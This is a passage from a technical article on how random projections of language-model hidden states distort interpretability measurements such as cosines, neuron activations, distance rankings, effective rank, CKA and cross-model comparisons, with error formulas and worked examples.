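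Near-parallel hidden states are therefore an exception to the rule that projection makes single-item measurements inaccurate. A projected cosine of 0.96 is accurate to about 0.005. An analyst can conclude very little from a projected cosine of 0.05, because perpendicular states often produce it, and the first row of the table shows that no better formula would help. The problem is worse when searching for unusual pairs, since about 50 of every million pairs of perpendicular states would have a projected cosine above 0.25 or below −0.25.

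A researcher can remove part of the error by computing each hidden state's exact norm before discarding the state and storing it as a 257th number. Norms then have no error, and *Approximating Higher-Order Distances Using Random Projections* (2012) notes that exact norms also improve estimates of distances and inner products. The squared distance between two states equals the sum of their squared norms minus twice their inner product, so only the inner product still needs an estimate. For two perpendicular hidden states of equal length, this lowers the relative error of the squared distance from 8.8% to 6.25% at k = 256. The improvement shrinks as the two states become more similar.

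### One neuron

The activation of neuron i is the inner product of the hidden state h with the vector eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. An analyst can therefore estimate the activation from the projection z = hR by taking the inner product of z with eᵢR, which is row i of R. By the formula for inner products, this estimate has a standard deviation of √((‖h‖² + hᵢ²)/k), or about ‖h‖/√k.

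If the squared length of h is spread over all d neurons, a typical activation has size ‖h‖/√d. The noise exceeds it by a factor of

(‖h‖/√k) / (‖h‖/√d) = √(d/k).

At k = 256, the noise in each estimate is about 4 times the typical activation size for width 4,096 and 1.7 times for width 768. For example, a hidden state with Euclidean length 64 in the wider model has activations of typical size 1, and the estimate of each activation has noise of about 4. If the activations vary independently with equal variance, the correlation across tokens between a neuron's true activation and its estimate is about 0.24.

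The estimate works for a neuron with an unusually large activation. In the same hidden state, an activation of 20 would be almost five times the noise in its estimate, and that neuron would hold about a tenth of the squared length of h. The same calculation applies to any direction fixed in advance, such as one that a researcher associates with a concept. The estimate rises above the noise when the direction holds well over 1/k of the squared length, or 0.4% when k = 256. An average neuron in a layer of width 4,096 holds 0.02%.

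### Differences between distances

Whether an 8.8% error in a squared distance matters depends on how much the distances differ from one another, because comparisons such as "token A is closer to B than to C" use only those differences. Sao calls the mean of the distances the baseline and the deviations from it the fluctuations. A projection can reproduce the baseline almost perfectly and still lose the fluctuations.

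The error formulas so far hold for any hidden states, because all the randomness came from R. To measure how much the squared distance D between two items varies, we also need a model of the data. Like Sao, we assume that the items are independent draws from a normal distribution. D then has the relative standard deviation √(2/r) given earlier. This is 20% at r = 50, about twice the projection's error, and 4.5% at r = 1,000, about half the projection's error.

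The correlation between true and projected squared distances puts the two numbers together. Choose units in which D has mean 1, so that its variance is 2/r. The projected squared distance is D multiplied by an independent factor C, which has mean 1 and variance 2/k. The mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means, so the projected squared distance has variance

(1 + 2/r)(1 + 2/k) − 1 = 2/r + 2/k + 4/(rk).

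Its covariance with D is 2/r, because C has mean 1. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of

(1 + (r + 2)/k)^(−1/2).

In this calculation the seed varies along with the pair. In a study with one recorded seed, all pairs share the same R, and part of the error then raises or lowers all distances together. For a fixed R, Sao gives the squared correlation as

[tr(MΣ²)]² / (tr(Σ²) × tr(MΣMΣ)),

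where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, M is RRᵀ and tr is the trace. Averaged over Gaussian matrices, tr(MΣ²) equals tr(Σ²), and tr(MΣMΣ) equals tr(Σ²) × (1 + (r + 1)/k). The correlation for a typical single seed is therefore about

(1 + (r + 1)/k)^(−1/2),

which hardly differs from the first result.

| Effective rank r | Natural spread of squared distances | Correlation at k = 64 | At k = 256 | At k = 1,024 |
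|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 2.2% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The formula contains the effective rank but not the width of the network. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer language models of width 768 from scratch on web text and measured their effective rank. In the five training runs that converged, it fell to roughly 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. At k = 256, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.98 for an effective rank of 10 and about 0.88 for 70. The effective rank of 50 in the running example is therefore realistic for a small model, but Oskin did not measure a model of width 4,096.

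A low effective rank usually means that a few directions hold most of the variance, so distances mainly reflect those directions. The projection preserves these distances well, but noise can still hide a feature in one of the weaker directions, for the same reason that it hides a typical neuron.

### Replacing the data with random vectors

In a September 2026 preprint, Sao asks whether a map that satisfies the lemma's bound must preserve anything about the individual items. His counterexample, which he calls an independent Gaussian replacement map, replaces each hidden state with a new random vector of k entries, drawn independently of the original. Only the scale depends on the data, and he chooses it to keep the average squared distance the same.

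Suppose the original states come from an isotropic normal distribution, which has the same variance in all d directions, so that r = d. If d is large, all their squared distances lie close to one common value. The squared distances among the replacement vectors lie close to the same value if k is large. Every ratio of new to old squared distance is then near 1, and the map satisfies the bound for all pairs. Sao proves that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ once k and d are both at least

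72 ln(4N/δ)/ε²,

where N is the number of pairs. Apart from the constant, this is the same dimension that the lemma requires. He also proves that a replacement map can't succeed with a substantially smaller k, which rules out the objection that the example relies on an oversized projection.

One simulation projected 100 points from 8,192 dimensions to 1,024, with an allowed distortion of 0.2. All 30 orthonormal projections, all 30 Gaussian projections and 28 of the 30 replacement maps satisfied the bound. In a separate trial that projected points to a quarter of their original width, the true squared distances had a correlation of 0.55 with those from an orthonormal projection and 0.01 with those from a replacement map, although both maps satisfied the bound.

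For 10,000 tokens, Sao's condition requires more than 42,000 dimensions at ε = 0.2, so the theorem doesn't apply to the running example. A direct calculation does apply, but it allows a larger distortion. If the wider model's states were isotropic, replacement vectors of 256 random numbers unrelated to the tokens would keep every pair within ε = 0.77 with a probability above 99%. This is the same distortion that the lemma's formula guarantees at k = 256.

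An analyst might object that the scale of the data is itself information, so Sao also considers a version that takes the scale from the measured mean of the squared distances. The replacement vectors then depend on the data only through that mean and still contain no information about which items are close to each other.

A real random projection is still better than a replacement map, but a study can't cite the bound as evidence that the projection preserved comparisons between its items. That evidence has to come from how the map works, and we can calculate how much a linear projection retains.

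### Limits for isotropic data

Sao proves that for isotropic normal data, no method of processing the projected vectors can recover more than a fraction k/d of the variance in a squared distance, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of R. At k = 256, this limit is a third for width 768 and a sixteenth for width 4,096.

The limit follows from writing the squared distance, after rescaling, as a sum of d independent squared normal draws. The projection reveals k of them, and the remaining d − k are independent of everything the analyst sees. The correlation between the known part and the total is √(k/d). A theorem by Dembo, Kagan and Shepp shows that applying a function to each, however complicated, cannot raise this correlation. The limit therefore also covers questions such as whether the distance exceeds some threshold.

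For isotropic data at width 4,096, the ordinary projected distance has a correlation of 0.24 with the true squared distance, close to the maximum of 0.25. At width 768, the correlation is 0.50 and the maximum is 0.58. Better processing would therefore help somewhat in the narrower model but hardly at all in the wider one.

Rankings suffer less than the variance figure suggests, since they depend on √(k/d) and not on k/d. Take a query item and two candidates, and ask which candidate is closer. If S is the difference between the two squared distances, its sign answers the question. It equals the inner product of two vectors: the difference between the candidates, and the sum of the candidates minus twice the query. For isotropic normal data these two vectors are independent. Once the first is fixed, S and its projected counterpart are jointly normal, with a correlation ρ that is typically near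 √(k/d). Two such variables have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

a formula due to Sheppard. Sao's exact result averages this expression over the distribution of ρ. It gives an agreement of about 58% at k/d = 1/16 and about 70% at k/d = 1/3, where guessing would give 50%.

Finding the nearest of many candidates is harder, because the true nearest neighbour has to remain closer than all the others after projection. For a fixed number q of candidates, Sao proves that the chance of finding it falls to 1/q, the rate of random guessing, as k/d approaches zero. In his simulation with eight candidates, width 10,000 and k = 20, the projected and true nearest neighbours agreed in 13.7% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An approximation he quotes for large numbers of candidates gives a success rate of roughly 0.2% with 9,999 candidates and a correlation of 0.25, as in the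 wider model. That is about 20 times the rate for guessing, but the analyst would still pick the wrong token almost every time.

A genuine projection, and not only a replacement map, can satisfy the bound and still give a useless ranking. Sao demonstrated this by projecting 100 points from 1,000,000 dimensions to 2,000. He measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the fraction of pairs in the same order minus the fraction in the opposite order. In 99% of trials, the largest distortion was at most 15% while the average rank correlation stayed within 0.1 of zero.

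### When the effective rank is far below the width

Hidden states with an effective rank of 50 are far from isotropic, and most of these pessimistic results then weaken.

The replacement map violates the bound if the states of the running example vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others. Their squared distances then have a natural spread of 20%, and the closest of the 49,995,000 pairs would have a squared distance of about a quarter of the mean. Replacement vectors of length 256 would put that pair roughly at the mean, stretching its squared distance about fourfold, which exceeds any allowed distortion below 1. For such data, satisfying the bound does require some information about which items are close.

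The ceiling on recoverable variance rises as well. For a general covariance matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances along its principal directions, Sao proves that no linear map to k dimensions allows an analyst to recover more than

(λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

of the variance in a squared distance. With 50 equal directions this is 100% for any k of at least 50. In general only a map that keeps the k directions of largest variance reaches the ceiling, and a random matrix doesn't choose its directions by variance. The formula for a typical seed nevertheless gives the ordinary projected distance a correlation of 0.91 at r = 50, so it accounts for 83% of the variance.

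Rankings improve as the correlation rises. For a correlation of 0.91, Sheppard's formula gives about an 87% chance that two candidates keep their order after projection, compared with 58% for isotropic data at width 4,096. The 87% is approximate because the correlation varies slightly from one pair of candidates to another. At an effective rank of 1,000, the same calculation gives about 65%.

If the hidden states lay exactly in a known 50-dimensional subspace, the 256 projected coordinates would determine the 50 coordinates within it, and therefore the activation of each of the 4,096 neurons. But the analyst would have to learn the subspace from original hidden states, and any variance outside it would add noise to the reconstruction.

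Other parts of the theory have no simple counterpart for uneven data. Sao shows that some functions of a distance can be easier to recover than the distance itself. In his example, one component of a squared distance accounts for four fifths of its variance, and the analyst sees only that component. The component's correlation with the distance is 0.89, but a quadratic function of the component has a correlation of at least 0.94 with a quadratic function of the distance. The k/d limit therefore applies to every function only for isotropic data and a few similar cases. Sao proves a wider version for projections that treat each principal direction separately. A random matrix does not do this, and he lists the remaining case as an open problem.

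The assumption of a normal distribution is a separate weakness. Sao expects similar laws for other distributions but warns that the constants may change. His result on nearest neighbours covers isotropic normal data, an orthonormal projection and a fixed number of candidates. Hidden states can form clusters. Tokens in different clusters may be so far apart that any reasonable projection preserves their order, while the order within a cluster depends on much smaller differences. A single correlation for the whole collection could hide both facts.

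### Larger k and more seeds

The most direct way to reduce the error is to raise k. We can solve the correlation formula for the dimension needed to reach a target correlation c:

k = (r + 1)c²/(1 − c²).

For c = 0.95, this is about 470 dimensions at r = 50, still fewer than the width of the smaller model. At r = 1,000 it is about 9,270, more than twice the width of the larger model, so the analyst would do better to keep the original hidden states. At any effective rank, estimating a single cosine near zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 requires k = 10,000.

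The other way to reduce the error is to project with S different seeds and average the results. For squared distances under Gaussian projections, this is exactly equivalent to one projection of dimension kS. Placing the S matrices side by side and dividing all entries by √S gives a matrix with kS columns whose entries have variance 1/(kS), which is an ordinary Gaussian projection. The squared length of a vector projected through it is the average of the S separate squared lengths. The error is therefore √(2/(kS)), so using four seeds at k = 256 reduces it from 8.8% to 4.4%. Inner products average in the same way. For cosines, the analyst should average the inner products and squared norms before dividing.

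Averaging saves no storage compared with a larger k. Sixteen projections to 256 dimensions take up 4,096 numbers per token, as many as the original hidden state of the wider model. They also contain less usable information if the analyst only averages them. For isotropic data of width d, Sao gives the correlation between the true squared distance and the average as

√(kS/(kS + d + 2)),

which is 0.71 for 16 seeds at width 4,096. Yet the 16 matrices side by side form a square matrix that almost surely has an inverse, so an analyst who knew the seeds could recover every hidden state exactly. The gap between averaging and the best possible method is widest at this point, where kS equals d. Well below it, averaging comes close to the best result because most of the loss comes from missing directions. Far above it, the error of the average shrinks towards zero.

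With orthonormal projections, averaging several is less accurate than using one with the same total number of dimensions. In the narrower model, averaging three independent projections at k = 256 gives a 4.2% error in a squared distance, while a single projection to 768 dimensions gives no error. Independent subspaces overlap, so the three projections cover some directions more than once and miss others.

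A researcher who knows something about the data can also adjust the vectors before projecting them. *Asymmetric Random Projections* describes a way to do this for inner products between two kinds of vectors. It transforms each kind differently, using samples from both distributions. The drawback is that the map is no longer data-oblivious.

When the original hidden states remain available, close comparisons don't have to rely on the projection alone. Sao points to similarity search, which can use compressed vectors to pick a short list of candidates and then compare those candidates at full precision. In the running example, an analyst could select the 100 tokens with the smallest projected distances to a query and compute their exact distances in the original 4,096 dimensions. This corrects the order within the list, but it misses the true nearest token if that token's projected distance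 was too large to make the list.

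## Which population statistics survive projection, and which do not

Averaging a projected statistic over many items reduces its error, but by less than the square root of the number of items, because the items share the same random projection. If a seed produces a projection that stretches one direction of the original space, it stretches that direction for every token, so the errors are correlated. At k = 256, the squared norm of one projected hidden state has an error of 8.8%. If the errors were independent, averaging 10,000 hidden states would divide this by √10,000 = 100, giving 0.09%, but the shared projection makes the actual error larger.

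### The error floor for total variance

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the hidden states of n tokens after we subtract their mean. Each projected squared norm has variance 2‖xᵢ‖⁴/k, and the errors of two tokens have a correlation equal to the squared cosine of the angle between their states. The covariance of the two errors is therefore 2(xᵢ · xⱼ)²/k. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances, so the projected total variance has a relative variance of

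(2/k) × Σᵢⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ)² / (Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²)².

The fraction on the right equals 1/r. Its numerator, the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix, is n² tr(Σ²), and its denominator is n² (tr Σ)². The relative error of the total variance is therefore

√(2/(kr)),

which does not contain the number of items. In the running example it is 1.25%, seven times better than for a single token and 14 times worse than the naive figure.

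When all states have the same length, 1/r is the average squared cosine over all pairs of tokens. So r acts as the number of tokens with independent errors, and tokens beyond that number mostly repeat errors already in the average. The table shows this for states of equal length with an average squared cosine of 1/50 between different tokens.

| Tokens averaged | Error if tokens had independent errors | Actual error at k = 256 |
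|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.88% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.28% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 1.25% |

The four items from the first section, (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), show the effect on a small scale. The variances of the two coordinates are 2 and 0.5. If we project the items to one coordinate with standard normal entries g₁ and g₂, the projected total variance is 2g₁² + 0.5g₂². Over random draws of g₁ and g₂, this has a mean of 2.5, the correct value, and a standard deviation of √8.5, about 2.9. Adding a thousand copies of each item would not change the expression.

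The mean squared distance over all pairs has the same relative error, because it is a fixed multiple of the total variance. If the two models in the running example use independent projection matrices, the relative difference between their total variances has an error of about 1.8%. A 10% difference in total variance would therefore be clear evidence that the models differ, unlike a 10% difference in the squared norm of one token.

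Numerical analysts call this calculation trace estimation. To estimate the trace of a matrix A that they can only multiply by vectors, they draw random vectors g and average gᵀAg. *Hutch++* (2020) credits the version with random signs to Hutchinson and the version with normal draws to Girard. The total variance after a Gaussian projection is Girard's estimate of tr(Σ) from k random vectors. According to *Dynamic Trace Estimation* (2021), the variance of such an estimate is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of A, divided by the number of vectors. For a covariance matrix Σ, that sum is tr(Σ²), which is where the effective rank comes from. Random signs give a smaller variance than normal draws, but *Improved bounds on sample size for implicit matrix trace estimators* (2013) reports that Avron and Toledo obtained a better guarantee for normal draws and doubted that the smallest variance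 is the best criterion in practice.

An orthonormal projection has a slightly lower error floor, about 1.2% for width 4,096 and 1.0% for width 768. If the states vary equally in every direction, the projection has no error, because every k-dimensional subspace contains exactly k/d of the variance.

The 10,000 tokens are usually a sample from a much larger collection, which adds a sampling error. For independent tokens with normally distributed states, this error is about 0.2% in the running example. It falls below the projection error at about 300 tokens, so collecting more than a few thousand barely improves the estimate of total variance. Raising k or averaging over more seeds reduces the projection error. An analyst can avoid the projection error by computing the exact total variance before discarding the states, which requires storing one number per layer.

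### When one direction dominates

The gain from averaging depends on r, and r can collapse when the analyst does not subtract the mean. The mean squared norm equals ‖μ‖² plus the total variance, where μ is the mean state. The mean state is a single vector, so its projected squared length has an error of 8.8% however many tokens contribute to it. Let s be the share of the mean squared norm that comes from μ. If the states vary little along μ itself, the effective rank of the uncentred data is about

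1 / (s² + (1 − s)²/r),

and substituting it for r in the floor gives the error of the mean squared norm.

| Share of the mean, s | Effective rank without centring | Error of the mean squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.25% |
| 25% | 13.6 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 8.0% |

Language models develop large shared means. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and examined the activations entering its feed-forward blocks (*The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*). Late in training, nearly every token in the deepest layer had a positive cosine with the mean. The mean also had a cosine near 0.99 with the strongest direction of the uncentred data. Its strength, measured as the ratio of ‖μ‖ to the root mean squared norm, which is √s, generally rose during training, most in the early and middle layers.

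Centring the states removes this problem. Projection is linear, so the mean of the projected states is the projection of the mean state, and subtracting it after projection gives the same result as subtracting it before. The mean doesn't affect distances because it cancels in every difference between states. An analyst who needs the mean squared norm can store the exact ‖μ‖² and add the total variance of the projected states.

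A few extreme tokens cause a similar collapse that centring does not repair. In many language models the first token of the text acquires an enormous hidden state, called a massive activation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured this in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the first token's norm rose by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. The paper proves that if this token's squared norm is c times the sum of the other tokens' squared norms, one direction contains at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared norm. In the middle layers of the 410-million-parameter model, the bound was nearly exact and the table of hidden states was close to rank one. The paper also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B. When the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token was removed, that token's norm stayed within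 a factor of two of the other tokens' norms and the collapse did not occur.

Using more prompts doesn't help, because the first tokens of different prompts resemble one another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once the massive activation has appeared, the hidden state of its token keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. Suppose the 10,000 tokens come from 100 prompts of 100 tokens each, and the first token of each prompt has a norm 1,000 times that of the others. The first tokens then account for about 99.99% of the variance even after centring, so the effective rank is close to 1 and the error in the total variance is nearly as large as for a single item.

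Models differ widely in how large their activations get and in how many directions explain most of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of such models, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance. In Llama 3 8B, the largest activations were only 30 to 40, and hundreds of directions were needed. This seems to contradict Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found massive activations on the first token in the same model. The two analyses may have included different tokens. An analyst should therefore check for extreme tokens before projecting and report them separately. Otherwise the assumed effective rank of 50 may be far too high.

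### The bias in effective rank

An average over many items can also converge to the wrong value. Total variance avoids this because it sums squared norms, which are correct on average over seeds. Effective rank depends on squared inner products, and squaring turns their random errors into a systematic one.

Under a Gaussian projection, the projected inner product of x and y averages x · y, with the variance derived in the previous section. The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so the projected inner product has an average square of

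(x · y)² + (‖x‖²‖y‖² + (x · y)²)/k.

For two perpendicular states the true value is zero, but the projected value averages ‖x‖²‖y‖²/k. These contributions are all positive and cannot cancel. Summing over all pairs and dividing by the square of the total squared length turns the true value, 1/r, into

1/r′ ≈ (1 + 1/k)/r + 1/k,

where r′ is the effective rank of the projected states. The relation is approximate because r′ is a ratio of two random quantities.

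| True effective rank | Reading at k = 64 | At k = 256 | At k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 28 | 42 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 204 | 506 |
| 4,096 | 63 | 241 | 819 |

At a given k, the readings keep the order of the true values but shrink the differences between them. Effective ranks of 1,000 and 50 differ by a factor of 20, but their readings at k = 256 differ by a factor of only 4.9. The formula doesn't contain the width, so two models with the same effective rank get the same reading at the same k, whatever their widths. Readings taken at different k are not comparable without a correction.

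Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, found nearly the same law for experiments that record only some of the neurons. With P items and Q neurons, the reciprocal of the measured effective rank is approximately 1/P + 1/Q + 1/r. They compare this to the law for parallel resistors, in which the smallest resistance has the most influence. For isotropic data, Sao gives kd/(k + d + 1), which matches our formula at r = d. In one of his simulations, this expression equalled 14.81 and the average over 3,000 Gaussian matrices was 14.84.

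The number of items, P, also affects the measured effective rank. With 10,000 tokens, 1/P is only 0.0001, which lowers a reading of 204 to 200, but the effect is much larger for small collections. Chun and colleagues measured the hidden states of a Llama 3 model of width 4,096 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary formula greatly underestimated the effective rank in every layer, although it preserved the general pattern across layers.

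### Correcting effective rank

Solving the relation for r gives the correction

r ≈ (k + 1)r′/(k − r′).

The correction turns a reading of 41.7 at k = 256 into 257 × 41.7/214.3 = 50. It becomes unstable as r′ approaches k, because the denominator, k − r′, approaches zero. A small relative error in the reading grows by a factor of k/(k − r′), which is about 1 + r/k. At k = 256, this factor is 1.2 for a true effective rank of 50, 4.9 for 1,000 and 17 for 4,096. A reading of 250 would give about 10,700, more than twice the width of the larger model. As a rule of thumb, the correction is reliable when the true effective rank is well below k.

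The errors this factor magnifies often come from effects the formula omits. If the true effective rank is 1,000 and the sample has 10,000 tokens, the corrected value is 909 unless the analyst also allows for the 1/P term. The random error from the seed depends on how the variance is distributed. If the states vary equally in r directions, the corrected value varies by about 2/k, or 0.8%, between seeds. But an effective rank of 50 can also arise when one direction has 13% of the variance and 250 others share the rest equally. The strongest direction then accounts for most of tr(Σ²), and the corrected value varies by about 13% between seeds.

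Chun and colleagues remove the bias that comes from squaring an estimated inner product. Suppose we split the 256 projected coordinates into two halves. Each half gives an independent estimate of the inner product of two states, so the product of the two estimates averages to the true squared inner product. Their estimator extends this idea to every pair of different coordinates. It also averages only over different items, which removes the bias from having few items.

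The estimator was tested on artificial data with a true dimension of 50. The P inputs and the weights of the Q neurons were independent normal vectors with 50 entries, and the data were their inner products plus a little noise. Apart from the noise and a constant scale, this is a Gaussian projection to Q coordinates, so the test applies directly to projected hidden states. The estimates stayed close to 50 over a wide range of P and Q, with a small bias when either was very small. That bias remains because the estimator is a ratio of two unbiased estimates, and such a ratio is generally biased. With 30 evenly spread states, k = 64 and a true effective rank of 1,000, the noise in the denominator would be about as large as the denominator.

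Noise in the hidden states has the opposite effect and raises the measured effective rank. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this for token representations averaged over many contexts. The noise that remains after averaging varies about equally in all directions, which pulls the effective rank towards the width. The amount of noise also differs between models, and the variance of a token's state across contexts varied by a factor of 700 between training runs. The paper's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and compute the effective rank from the covariance between the halves, in which independent noise averages to zero. Because noise and projection can partly offset each other, a plausible effective rank is not evidence that both errors are small.

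### A rule for other statistics

The two cases suggest that, in general, a population statistic survives projection when errors from many independent directions cancel and any remaining bias is small or correctable. The table applies this rule to the running example, where k = 256 and both models have an effective rank of 50.

| Statistic | Result after projection | More tokens help? |
|---|---|---|
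| Total variance, mean squared distance | 1.25% random error | only down to this floor |
| Effective rank | reads 42 instead of 50 | no, but correctable |
| Squared distance between two group means | 8.8% random error | no |
| Agreement on which of two tokens is closer | 87% instead of 100% | no |
| Similarity of two Gram matrices, true value 0.90 | reads about 0.75 | no, but correctable |
| Spread of squared norms across tokens | reads 22% instead of 20% | no, but correctable |

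The last row shows that projection can preserve an average without preserving the variation around it. For normally distributed states, squared norms have the same relative standard deviation as squared distances, √(2/r). After projection this becomes √(2/r′), because the projected states have a lower effective rank, r′. At r = 1,000 the measured spread is 9.9%, more than twice the true 4.5%, so an analyst could mistake projection noise for differences between tokens.

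### Differences between group means

Researchers often compare the average hidden states of two groups, such as tokens from true and false statements. The difference between the averages is computed from thousands of tokens, but it is still one vector, so projection gives its squared length an error of 8.8% and its length an error of 4.4%. Collecting more tokens makes the averages more precise but doesn't reduce either projection error.

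Whether the groups remain distinguishable depends instead on the difference between their means relative to the variation within each group. If that variation is isotropic, projection keeps on average a fraction k/d of the squared separation measured in standard deviations. Sao states this in terms of Fisher information, a measure of how well data distinguish between nearby values of a parameter. At k = 256, two groups whose means are 4 standard deviations apart would typically be 1 standard deviation apart in the wider model and 2.3 in the narrower one. The ratio of the squared distance to the total variance would stay nearly the same, so checking only that ratio would miss the loss. As with single items, there is no such loss if all the states lie in a known 50-dimensional subspace.

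### Nearest-neighbour overlap

A common way to compare two models is to find each token's nearest neighbours in both and count how many they share. Projection makes it harder to tell which of two tokens is closer, so the number of shared neighbours after projection differs from the number in the original models. Averaging over tokens gives a precise estimate of the projected number but does not remove this difference.

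Sao proves that, for isotropic normal data and an orthonormal projection, the average rank correlation between true and projected distances converges to a limit below 1 as the number of items grows. At width 4,096 and k = 256, the limit is about 0.16. With 10,000 tokens, his bound gives at least a 96% chance that the measured average is within 0.05 of that limit. Nearly every seed would therefore give the same low value, so agreement between seeds is not evidence of accuracy. As with the single nearest neighbour, the overlap between larger sets of true and projected nearest neighbours falls towards chance as k/d approaches zero. For the nearest 10 of 100 candidates, chance would be 10%.

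Projecting both models before comparing them introduces errors on both sides, which usually reduce the measured neighbour overlap. The size of the reduction depends on each model's effective rank, so a layer with a higher effective rank can appear to share fewer neighbours with another model even if the true overlap is the same. Raising k or using more seeds reduces this bias, but adding tokens does not.

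### Gram-matrix similarity

Kornblith and colleagues' centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two Gram matrices are. To compute it, one centres both matrices, sums the products of their matching entries, and divides this sum by the square root of each matrix's sum of squared entries. The result is 1 for Gram matrices that are identical up to scale.

If the two networks have independent projection matrices, the sum of products is correct on average, because independent errors cancel. But the sums of squares are too large for the same reason that effective rank reads too low. CKA therefore shrinks by a factor of about

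√(r₁′/r₁) × √(r₂′/r₂),

where the subscripts refer to the two networks. With an effective rank of 50 in both, this factor is 0.83 at k = 256, so a true CKA of 0.90 reads about 0.75. With an effective rank of 1,000 in both, it would read 0.18. Even a network compared with itself through two different seeds gets 0.83 at r = 50, whereas using one seed for both copies gives exactly 1. Comparing two layers of the same model with one shared matrix falls outside this formula, because their errors are not independent.

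Studies of sampled neurons have found the same tendency. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) shows that CKA falls as the number of neurons decreases, and calls the values from very few neurons completely misleading. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that an estimator corrected only for the limited number of items still underestimates similarity, especially for high-dimensional representations, as the factor above would predict. The paper proposes a correction for both items and neurons. For Gaussian projections, an analyst can also correct both effective ranks and then divide the measured CKA by the factor above, though any instability in the rank corrections carries over to the result.

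*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) proves that CKA and several other popular measures have no unbiased estimator. It recommends a related distance that does have one, and shows that the error in estimating similarity does not grow uncontrollably with the number of dimensions. An unbiased estimate still varies from seed to seed, so k must also be large enough.

### The shape of the covariance

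The shape of a covariance matrix describes how the variance differs between directions once we ignore the total. Sao calculates how much information about it survives an orthonormal projection when the differences involve many directions, each contributing a little. On average the retained fraction is

(k − 1)(k + 2) / ((d − 1)(d + 2)),

or about (k/d)². At k = 256 this is 11% for width 768 and 0.4% for width 4,096. Since the information grows in proportion to the number of items, detecting the same small difference in shape would take about 9 times as many tokens in the narrower model and 255 times as many in the wider one. Sao checked the formula by projecting from 40 dimensions to 8. It predicted a fraction of 0.0427, and the simulation gave 0.0430.

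The square arises because the projection loses information in two ways. It discards directions, and it mixes many original directions into each one it keeps, which averages out their high and low variances. Suppose half of the wider model's 4,096 directions have variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5. A random direction mixes them all, so its variance is close to 1, with a standard deviation of only about 0.011 across random directions. The projected states therefore look almost equally variable in every direction. Sao credits Sanjoy Dasgupta with discovering this effect.

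His calculation considers small departures from isotropic data. States that vary in only a few dozen directions behave differently, and projection can make their covariance look less uniform than it is. With 50 directions of equal variance and a Gaussian projection to 256 dimensions, the variances along the principal directions of the projected states range from about 0.3 to 2.1 times the true value, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. An analyst who saw this sevenfold range might wrongly conclude that some directions matter much more than others.

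A single strong direction is easier to detect. Suppose one direction has 5% of the variance in the wider model and the others share the rest equally. Before projection, its variance is about 216 times that of any other direction. After projection to 256 dimensions, it still has about 5% of the total, but each of the remaining dimensions has a larger share, so the ratio falls to about 13, which is still easy to see. After projection to k dimensions, the ratio is roughly k times the direction's share of the variance, so a direction with much less than 1/k of the variance, or 0.4% in this example, can no longer be distinguished from the others. Sao gives no general threshold for detection, because detection also depends on the number of items, the rest of the covariance and the purpose of the analysis.

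## What a shared dimension does and does not make comparable

Once the hidden states of both networks have 256 coordinates, an analyst can subtract one state from the other or compute the cosine between them. The result provides almost no information about how the networks are related, because projection gives both states the same number of coordinates without making the coordinates of one correspond to those of the other.

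### One token in two networks

Let x be a token's hidden state in the narrower model and y its hidden state in the wider one. We project them to k = 256 dimensions with independent Gaussian matrices R₁ and R₂. The coordinates of xR₁ are independent normal draws with equal variance, so the direction of xR₁ is uniformly random. The same is true of yR₂, and the two directions are independent. Their cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√k, which is 0.0625.

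The distribution of this cosine does not depend on x or y. It stays the same if the second network is an exact copy of the first, if the networks have nothing in common, or if the two states belong to different tokens. A cosine near zero is therefore not evidence that the networks represent the token differently. The squared distance between the projected states is no more useful, because it averages ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². Two identical states of length 1 end up about as far apart as two perpendicular ones.

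Averaging over all 10,000 tokens does not help. If we centre the states, scale them to a mean squared norm of 1, and average the inner products between matching tokens, the result has mean zero over seeds. For two exact copies of a network with effective rank r, the standard deviation of this average is 1/√(kr), or 0.009 in the running example, so even identical networks give a value close to zero.

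Skipping the centring step can produce a convincing false result. If the mean state accounts for 90% of the squared norm in both networks, most tokens receive nearly the same cosine, typically about 0.06 in magnitude. An analyst who treats the 10,000 tokens as independent would find this cosine highly significant, but another pair of seeds could reverse its sign.

### Reusing the seed

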